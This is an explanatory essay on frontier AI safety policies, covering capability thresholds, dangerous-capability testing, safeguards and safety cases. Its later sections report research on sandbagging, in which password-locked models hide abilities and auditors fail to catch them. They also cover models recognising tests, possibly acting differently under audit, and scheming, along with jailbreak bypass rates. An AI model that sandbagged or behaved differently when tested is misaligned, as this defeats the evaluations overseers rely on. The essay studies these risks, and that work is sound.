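The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are based on a system's intended purpose. In 2023, while EU legislators were still negotiating those duties, researchers at a US nonprofit were working on what a developer should do if its next model could help cause severe harm, even though nobody had built it for that.

ARC Evals, the nonprofit later renamed METR, tested whether language models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. By the summer of 2023, several companies had promised the White House that they would test for self-replication too. Some biologists had also argued that models might remove barriers that had held back earlier biological weapons programmes. But companies still needed a way to decide what to do about the test results. In a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme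 Security*, METR's policy director traced the answer to early 2023, when METR and a few advisers settled on asking developers which specific abilities they would be unprepared to handle safely if their models had them.

### The first policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September, a week before METR published the proposal it was based on. Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2 because it sometimes gave weapons-related information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it can complete half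 of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic did not define level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the nonprofit METR, lists what a good policy should contain: the abilities a developer cannot yet handle, the protections it would need to handle them, tests that give early warning, a plan for pausing if the protections are not ready, and ways for others to check that the developer keeps its commitments. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough. It reworded the paper's introduction a month later because some readers worried that it was offering these policies as a substitute for regulation.

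The UK government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the government's guide to reading those policies, came out a few days before the summit. It described nine groups of safety practices, including thresholds of this kind, but the government required none of them. The guide said thresholds should be clear enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also advised companies to consult outsiders when setting thresholds, because the rest of society bears much of the risk.

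OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December. It covered four areas of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's autonomy (Dawn, 2023). OpenAI would score each model from "low" to "critical" in every area, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the score with safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

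In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which named "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose severe risks. This first version defined the levels fairly clearly but was much vaguer about the protections they would trigger. As Karnofsky noted in his Carnegie Endowment primer, Google DeepMind did not specify which protections went with which level and would instead choose them case by case.

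The same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more signed later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they had chosen them, and to keep risks below them. If they could not, then "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their policies. According to Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, 17 Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments. The Seoul commitments did not require companies to define intolerable risk by capability. For example, a footnote let them take account of where and how they deployed a model.

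### One commitment, part by part

Karnofsky's weapons example is clearer than any company's policy, partly because he wrote it without the same legal and commercial constraints. He has a conflict of interest, though, which he discloses. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

The example depends on a threat scenario, an account of how the harm would come about. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. An expert might guide a beginner remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. If a model could replace that expert, far more people could carry out an attack. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis, noting that tight controls on ingredients, or on companies that make DNA to order, might stop even a beginner with excellent advice. If so, a developer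 could spend heavily on guarding against an attack that was never feasible.

The threshold restates this scenario as an ability of the model. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, no deep expertise in the subject, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model's advice would have to give this person, for instance, more than a 10% chance of success. Karnofsky doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's beta framework used a looser phrase, "meaningfully improved assistance", and Pistillo reports the criticism that reasonable observers could disagree about what it means. A threshold this open to interpretation would fail the UK government's standard.

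A threshold for uplift also needs a baseline. Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. Otherwise a developer could justify releasing a dangerous model by arguing that it added little to the danger from one a competitor had already released.

To test whether a model has crossed the threshold, testers would ideally give two groups of beginners the same equipment and ask both to make the weapon, but let only one group use the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can ask people to do harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. This is slow and expensive, and in 2024 most developers relied on tests that were much easier to run, such as sets of biology questions.

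The easy tests are informative mainly when a model does badly. A model that answers biology questions worse than a person without AI is unlikely to make a good expert adviser, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of practical work. Developers would therefore need harder tests as models improved. In a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in principle. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

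Testers may miss signs of a dangerous ability, and protections can take years to build. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that protections become compulsory when tests suggest the ability is near, before a model has clearly crossed the threshold. Anthropic built such a buffer into its definition of level 3. A model counted if further training, better tools or cleverer prompts could bring it to that level for less than 1% of its original training cost. METR warned that nobody yet knew how to build tests that caught the early signs without constantly triggering false alarms. A wide buffer makes these more likely.

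Crossing the threshold triggers two kinds of safeguard. The first kind stops users from getting the dangerous advice, for example by training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, or removing the relevant knowledge from the model. Karnofsky suggests judging these safeguards by red teaming, in which a team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to get the advice and approves the safeguards only if it fails. The second kind protects the model's weights from theft. "Secure enough" is harder to define for this kind, because a single weak point can undo all the other protections. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore drew on guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, for the security needed against different kinds of attacker. At level 3, Anthropic wanted criminals and terrorists to be unlikely to steal the weights, and governments to succeed only at significant expense.

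Under these policies, someone at the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's 2025 version, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an internal group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision and can accept residual risks. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, so he has an obvious reason to find the safeguards adequate. Karnofsky found that two of the first three policies gave the board or the wider company a role in key decisions and mentioned plans for outside audits. He thought the commitments would eventually need qualified external auditors and the force of law.

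If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer must halt release or further training, depending on which kind of safeguard has failed. A developer that cannot reliably prevent misuse can keep the model but must not release it, and one that cannot secure the weights should stop training similar models. METR asked the developer only to secure the existing weights as well as it could during the pause, a milder requirement than Karnofsky's rule against keeping the model at all.

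Both also allowed an exception for cases where a competitor without such a policy is about to build something more capable. A careful developer may then decide that stopping would only give the competitor the lead. METR would let the developer continue in some scenarios, but only if it had exhausted other options, such as pressing hard for regulation, and told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. That announcement would be humiliating, which is presumably part of the reason for requiring it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite of the original, still addresses the problem in an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

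### Why capability?

A developer could use something other than capability as the trigger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares the main options. The Forum is an association of AI developers, so it is partly explaining its own members' choices.

The simplest option is a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better methods can make a smaller model dangerous, and a large model may be harmless. The Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer testing.

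A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. This is closest to what people actually care about, but very hard to estimate. Suppose five people a year would attempt an attack with a model's help, and its advice raised each one's chance of success by one percentage point. The expected number of extra attacks would be:

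5 × 0.01 = 0.05 per year, or one every 20 years

Laboratory tests could help estimate the one percentage point, but not the five people. If each number could be ten times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one extra attack every 2,000 years to five a year. A company with a limit of one per century could not tell whether the model exceeded it.

*Responsible Scaling*, in which the think tank IAPS compared the UK guidance with Anthropic's policy, tentatively proposed numerical risk limits. Its range for the maximum runs from 0.01% to 0.00000001% a year, a factor of a million. Companies would choose a figure in that range for Anthropic's level 4 and set a limit a hundred times lower for level 3. Aviation regulators can narrow such ranges using decades of accident data, which AI developers don't have. The proposal at least shows what a company would have to state openly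 if it used a risk threshold.

Meta uses outcome thresholds. It identifies catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of these scenarios. This ties the assessment to specific threats and avoids restricting useful abilities that wouldn't enable any of the scenarios. However, because of the word "uniquely", a model could fall below the threshold if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic tried to rule out this argument with its baseline.

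According to the Forum, capability thresholds became the most common because they are a compromise. They track danger more closely than compute does, and companies can test for them now, while reliable risk estimates do not exist. But a capability threshold ignores context. The same knowledge of virology is more dangerous in a public chatbot than in a model that only a few vetted scientists can use.

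Setting a capability threshold also requires a judgement about acceptable risk. A threshold set at a 10% chance of success, rather than 1%, tolerates more danger before the protections apply. The recruitment firm made a similar judgement when it chose its 5-point limit, but it had to state that limit in writing.

### Twelve policies compared

By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and METR had found 12 published policies. METR checked each policy for nine common elements. The table shows six of those elements.

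| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 of 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 of 12 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

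All twelve companies promised safeguards, but only six have policies that contain a capability threshold and both halt conditions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other six policies use the language of if-then commitments but lack at least one of these elements.

The counts also include both strong and weak promises. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. METR also credits Nvidia with a condition for halting development, citing a passage that mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary." Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, but allows itself to proceed if it judges another level adequate, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

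xAI's policy is an odd fit for the first row of the table. For biology and chemistry, it will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This measures how often the model refuses and not what it is able to do. xAI also requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. These are limits on propensity, and they work much like the recruitment firm's limit on its shortlisting gap. They are at least numbers, although a model could lie 49% of the time and still meet the second one.

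The policies are more alike in the dangers they cover. All twelve except Cohere's include biological or chemical weapons in some form, and the other common subjects are cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Their thresholds differ, however, even for biological weapons. Anthropic's 2025 version sets the threshold at significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Amazon's sets it at enabling a non-expert to produce and use a weapon reliably, which is a higher bar, so a model could plausibly cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's.

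### The harms that fit

Capability thresholds are well suited to weapons risks. Experts can describe the steps that lead to an attack and test whether a model helps with them, and a developer can withhold the model or guard its weights before anyone is hurt.

Karnofsky accepts that the approach suits other harms much less well. It is meant for risks where prevention is feasible and important. When damage builds up through many smaller incidents, he thinks it may be better to monitor and respond than to make precise promises in advance. An unfair recruitment tool causes this kind of damage, and some applicants will already have missed out on jobs by the time anyone responds.

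Anthropic deliberately made its policy narrow. The 2023 version defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The word "directly" excludes broader changes in society in which AI plays only a part. Anthropic described these as important but outside the policy's scope, and said it worked on bias, misinformation and privacy separately.

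The bar is this high partly because the remedy is severe. A company that promises to stop training its most valuable product will want to limit that promise to extreme cases, and it would soon abandon a policy that halted development over every biased answer. A short list of dangers also helps a company plan. Anthropic reported that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for level 3.

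The policies were also experimental. In December 2024 a Carnegie Endowment publication described them as something like a minimum viable product, the software industry's term for a first version just good enough to learn from. It made sense to begin with a few dangers and add more later. But companies can also remove dangers when they revise their policies. OpenAI's beta framework covered persuasion, for example, but the 2025 version applied new criteria for which risks to track and dropped persuasion.

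## From 2023: Proving a property and ruling out a capability

A developer's own policy requires no extra protections for a model that stays below every capability threshold. The developer therefore most wants a negative finding from its testers, for example that the model cannot help a beginner make a weapon. The recruitment firm wants a positive finding, that its tool treats men and women alike. Both findings rest on tests but need different kinds of evidence.

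The firm's claim is about a rate across a defined population of uses. A large enough sample of applicants can therefore support it within a known margin of error, as the firm's larger test did, and a few badly scored CVs don't refute it.

The claim "the model cannot do X" covers every way of getting the model to do X, including every wording, tool, amount of computing time and further round of training. Nobody can list all of these, so nobody can sample them at random. One success refutes the claim, but however many methods fail, another might still work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat test results as lower bounds on what a model can do, since a model that fails a task under the test conditions might succeed under others. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on such tests, had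 already called them necessary but not sufficient, partly because models sometimes have abilities that researchers haven't noticed.

### No successes in sixty attempts

Suppose testers ask the chat model a pathogen question 60 times by the same method and never get a useful answer. The formula the recruitment firm used fails here because a success rate of zero makes the margin of error zero too, as if 60 failures had proved that the model never gives a useful answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) similarly warns that the company's own confidence intervals can be too narrow when a model almost always fails and the testers have made few attempts.

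It is better to ask how high the true success rate could be before 60 failures in a row became implausible. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The model could be giving a useful answer almost one time in 20. When every attempt fails, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. The testers would need about 300 attempts, all failures, to lower the bound to one in 100, and about 30,000 to lower it to one in 10,000.

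Low rates matter because a user can try again. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So a persistent user would probably succeed, even though all 60 attempts in a test would fail 55% of the time. At the upper bound of 4.9%, the user would almost certainly succeed within 100 tries.

But real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one wording may refuse it every time, while a user who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. A beginner would also have to recognise the one good answer among 99 bad ones. More importantly, the 5% bound applies only to the method the testers used. The same model with a search tool or a better prompt has a different success rate, which the 60 failures do not limit.

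Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to forecast how models behave over many more queries. They note that a typical test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. For each test query, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model had not given one. They then measured how quickly the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries and extended the trend. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that later queries resemble those in the test, so it can't forecast what happens when someone invents a new kind of query.

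### Drawing out too little

Testers under-elicit an ability when they fail to find it in a model that has it. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On a hacking benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. Another team gave it better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of those flaws at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Under a policy with a 50% threshold, the model would have been below the threshold in the first test and above it in the second.

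For this reason, if a claim about a model's abilities omits the elicitation method, *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats it as a claim about a test configuration. Even small changes in the configuration can affect scores. In 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and run code, when the product apparently changed. Instead of working through long chains of searches and calculations, it began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. On some of the biology tests, its scores fell below those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. If SecureBio had not noticed the change, it could easily have mistaken the lower scores for the limit of the model's abilities.

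To rule out misuse, though, testers only have to find more of what a model can do than an attacker would, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if the testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, or permission to train it further. OpenAI used both for ChatGPT Agent. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. They also help less against a government, which may have better experts than the company. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 overlooked important threats or drew out too little of what the models could do.

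Some negative results are still informative. If skilled testers work for months with every advantage and the model still fails at the easiest steps, it is reasonable to conclude that a beginner with a chat window won't get much further. The inference is much weaker when the model nearly succeeds, because a modest improvement in method could then get it past the threshold, and this is also when the company most needs an answer.

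Testers could at least publish what they tried. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish each result as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions, and that independent groups get the resources to try methods the developer could not. An evidence file for the recruitment tool has a similar purpose, but the firm can usually share its test method without helping anyone discriminate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that better methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. A developer may therefore have the most reason to withhold the details an outsider would need to check a capability test.

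### Models that underperform or recognise tests

A model can also score below its true ability because it conceals what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because someone trained it to, because a developer tried and failed to remove dangerous knowledge, or, in a future model, because it was pursuing some aim of its own.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as a fondness for double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It classified only one model correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. With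 another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

Training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of the test task did restore their full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so the auditors could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability threshold, because the tester needs to know what the model can do and doesn't need to know why it scored badly before. But Taylor and colleagues caution that models with passwords may be easier to restore than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own, and they had too few models to estimate an error rate. The method also requires a correct demonstration, which nobody can write if no human has the ability.

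A model that sandbags only in tests has to recognise them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Their main score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the tested models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest.

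Li and colleagues measured an ability, not a propensity, so their results do not show that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Other studies they cite give some reason for concern. For example, when researchers altered the internal signals linked to this recognition, the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

Evaluation awareness can also undermine evidence about properties. A model that could distinguish an audit from ordinary work might refuse dangerous questions, or score applicants evenly, only during the audit. The firm's confidence interval assumes that the tool treats the test CVs as it treats real ones. If it doesn't, testing another 10,000 people will narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

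These results still do not show whether any particular model has a hidden dangerous ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that such an ability exists.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came closer than any earlier public study to Karnofsky's ideal test, which compares beginners with and without a model.

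For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

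The main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did, and the difference was not significant. But the group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them.

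Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that access to a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by about a quarter or made it more than two and a half times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers when people asked which genetic sequences and materials they needed.

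The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it cannot show whether those models had crossed a threshold. The first problem is its size. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the real rates were far lower. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Its finding of "no significant difference" therefore has the same weakness as the one from the firm's first, small test of its shortlists.

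The threshold would still be undefined even with more participants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out the thresholds of six companies, all of which describe the help a model gives with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", with no number attached. A company could call a factor of 1.42 modest, as Hong and colleagues do, or decide that even a small increase is significant when the result might be an epidemic.

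The companies also use different baselines. Anthropic's threshold compares the model with online resources from 2023 and allows the attacker up to a year, while OpenAI's compares it with the tools available in 2021. The trial's baseline was the 2025 internet without AI, and it ran for eight weeks in four-hour sessions.

The trial also measured the average performance of beginners from the Boston area who had four hours of training in how to use the models. An attacker might be unusually patient or good at getting answers, whereas 40% of the participants with models never even uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. In other ways, the trial was easier than an attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a single project.

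Even a much larger trial would probably provide only part of the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of test because no single one is likely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. However, it says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

### "Could not rule out"

Companies could not wait for an answer to that question. Anthropic had placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet safely below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the model had improved somewhat on related tasks, so the company decided to prepare stronger protections for its next leading model. It released that model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 under level 3 of its policy. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed this level. But the model did clearly better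 than its predecessor on some tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic therefore "could not rule out" that the model needed the protections. It planned to keep testing and said it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it released ChatGPT Agent. Its threshold for "High" capability in biology was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Seven outside experts found that the model performed about as well as a specialist on knowledge questions, but they thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement. They also found that it got some details wrong in ways that could set someone back by months. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but treated it as "High" anyway. Its previous models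 were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that small improvements could together take a model across, even if none of them looked decisive. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed that releasing the model without the corresponding safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI then treated gpt-5-thinking, a version of its next main model, the same way.

These decisions reversed the burden of proof, so testers no longer had to show that a model was dangerous before the protections applied. This was sensible because tests can easily miss an ability, and it let both companies act while the experts still disagreed. But filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work.

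Neither company gave a rule for how close to a threshold a model must come before the burden shifts. Even after the change, Anthropic still had to rule out that Claude Opus 4 required the stricter level 4, although that claim is easier to defend if the model is well short of that level. Both companies also had protections ready, so they could assume their models had crossed the threshold and still release them. Their 2025 decisions are therefore weak evidence of what either would do if that assumption meant withholding a model.

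### From ability back to robustness

Once a company presumes that its model can help with a weapon, further tests of that ability matter much less, and the case for release depends on whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's policy requires level 3 models to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the ability in question. The EU's expert group had put technical robustness on its list of properties in 2019. Anthropic's policy starts with a capability threshold but also requires a property from that list, though for a much narrower set of uses and against a much more determined opponent.

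The main safeguard for Claude Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, separate models that scan questions and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Some of their performance is easy to express as a rate, such as how often they block a harmless question from a biology student. Anthropic says it reduced such errors significantly before release.

The rate at which they stop attackers is harder to interpret, because attackers choose their own questions. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent by adding a known jailbreak to requests about non-violent crimes, and it responded safely 98.7% of the time. But if each new attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. No fixed set of test questions can establish that nobody can get past the safeguards, because that claim covers every possible method of attack.

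However, robustness is a less strict standard than inability. Safeguards can still be effective after one successful jailbreak, whereas the claim that a model cannot help make a weapon is false if anyone succeeds in making one with its help. Anthropic argues that anyone making such a weapon would need help many times over a long period. It therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks, which reliably bypass the protections for many different questions, and does not try to stop the model from sharing every commonly available fact.

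A developer can also repair safeguards after release. Anthropic pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, monitors conversations, and aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of finding a new technique. Paid testers and others had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it fixed. "No classifier is perfect", it concedes, but the standard requires only that misuse be hard enough, for long enough, that an attacker is unlikely to get all the help he needs. Someone still has to judge whether it is that hard, and in May 2025 Anthropic itself judged that its measures met the standard.

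### Safety cases

A developer may therefore need to argue that the model lacks some abilities, that safeguards contain others, and perhaps that the model has no tendency to misuse what it can do. A safety case sets out these claims in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their policies, the UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on them in 2024, and OpenAI made them a requirement in 2026.

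*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) follows earlier work in dividing the arguments into three types, which rely on inability, control and alignment. For the imagined chat page, they might look like this:

| Argument | Example of a claim | Main evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot guide a beginner through making a pathogen | Failed attempts by skilled testers with every advantage | Someone finds a better method |
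| Control | The filters would stop a determined user who asks for that guidance | Attacks by red teams, monitoring after release | An attack that nobody tried gets through |
| Alignment | The model has no tendency to conceal its abilities or cause harm | Its behaviour in realistic tests | The model recognises the tests |

The control argument can support the safety case if the inability argument fails. Some developers of the method assume that the model is misaligned, so their safety case does not rely on the third argument. The recruitment firm could use the same format to argue that its tool is fair, citing its confidence interval as evidence.

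The main benefit of writing an argument down is that it exposes missing steps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* discusses an argument that a model could not cause harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) because it lacked stealth and awareness of its situation. The argument did not establish that every route to harm required both. A fuller version considered the routes separately and added controls. Such arguments may become harder to make as models get better at recognising tests, which is part of being aware of their situation.

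Feakins and colleagues find that safety cases for frontier AI often leave such gaps open. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A reader cannot tell why a set of failed tests should mean the system poses no risk.

Feakins and colleagues also object that AI researchers mostly write these cases at the end, when a company is deciding whether to release a finished model. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the case early in development and update it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of its design, and the tests only confirm this. An AI developer that starts after training can often say little more than that it looked for problems and found none. They therefore want the case to cover earlier choices too, such as whether to leave dangerous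 material out of the training data.

This is good advice, but it will help less with AI than with engines. Engineers choose what an engine can do, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Even with a complete record of careful choices, the developer would still need to show that no dangerous ability had appeared by accident.

The other danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a formality that justifies a decision someone has already made. A company that writes its own safety case just before a planned release has a strong incentive to look for arguments in favour of releasing. Feakins and colleagues mention a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning habits and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a properly made case is a way of collecting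 evidence throughout development.

Even a careful safety case can't express the uncertainty of all its claims in the same unit. The firm can give a margin of error for its shortlisting gap, but to support the claim that its model lacks a capability, the developer can only list the methods its testers tried and give a judgement about the ones they didn't.

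## 2023–2025: What critics of each approach say it misses

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. This in effect made GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, a crude capability threshold. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, informally called "Stochastic Parrots". The researchers who wrote that paper rejected the letter three days later in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023).

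No company had published a frontier safety policy yet, but the statement contains many of the objections critics later raised to such policies. Meanwhile, people more worried about catastrophe were criticizing ordinary product rules.

### Present harms and imagined ones

DAIR objected that the letter steered the debate towards hypothetical "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms that companies were already causing, such as worker exploitation, mass data theft, synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It blamed longtermism, a view that gives great moral weight to the far future, for drawing attention away from these harms. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

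DAIR wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for their products' outputs. It also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists whose work the companies had taken. Transparency and accountability are on every property list, but the 2019 lists were voluntary.

Critics of capability thresholds argue that developers spend money and skilled staff on preparing for attacks that nobody has carried out, while the approach does nothing for someone already wrongly rejected by a recruitment tool. Defenders usually reply that the protections apply only if a model acquires the dangerous ability, so a false alarm wastes few resources. That is true of the protections, but developers have to run the tests either way.

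*Nature* made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial that asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial, arguing, as its title suggests, that if the harm would be enormous, the bar for taking it seriously should be low. The EU's expert group had reasoned the same way in its 2018 draft. The weakness of this reasoning is that it still requires a probability estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor titled a July 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". A capability threshold partly avoids the problem, because testers can apply it without such an estimate.

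The criticism that capability thresholds are speculative applies mostly to the harms they cover, since an if-then commitment can also address a harm that investigators have already documented. But the if-then format does require some speculation, because a threshold is supposed to describe a danger before it occurs.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous

Companies wrote the first thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged the results. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares this with nuclear power, where early risk analyses established limits that society accepted and that engineers still apply to other dangerous systems. There are no such agreed limits for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, want democratic deliberation about how much harm to human life is acceptable. In the institute's announcement of the paper,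 Khlaaf complained that "vague claims of capabilities" were replacing proven methods of evaluation. The biological thresholds partly support her complaint, because they refer to "significant" and "meaningful" help without defining either term.

Many supporters of thresholds accept most of these criticisms. METR never expected voluntary promises to be enough. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls for governments to set the risk thresholds and for outside auditors to have full access to a model from the start of its development. Until there are laws, it calls for companies to make detailed if-then commitments and for outsiders to scrutinise those commitments.

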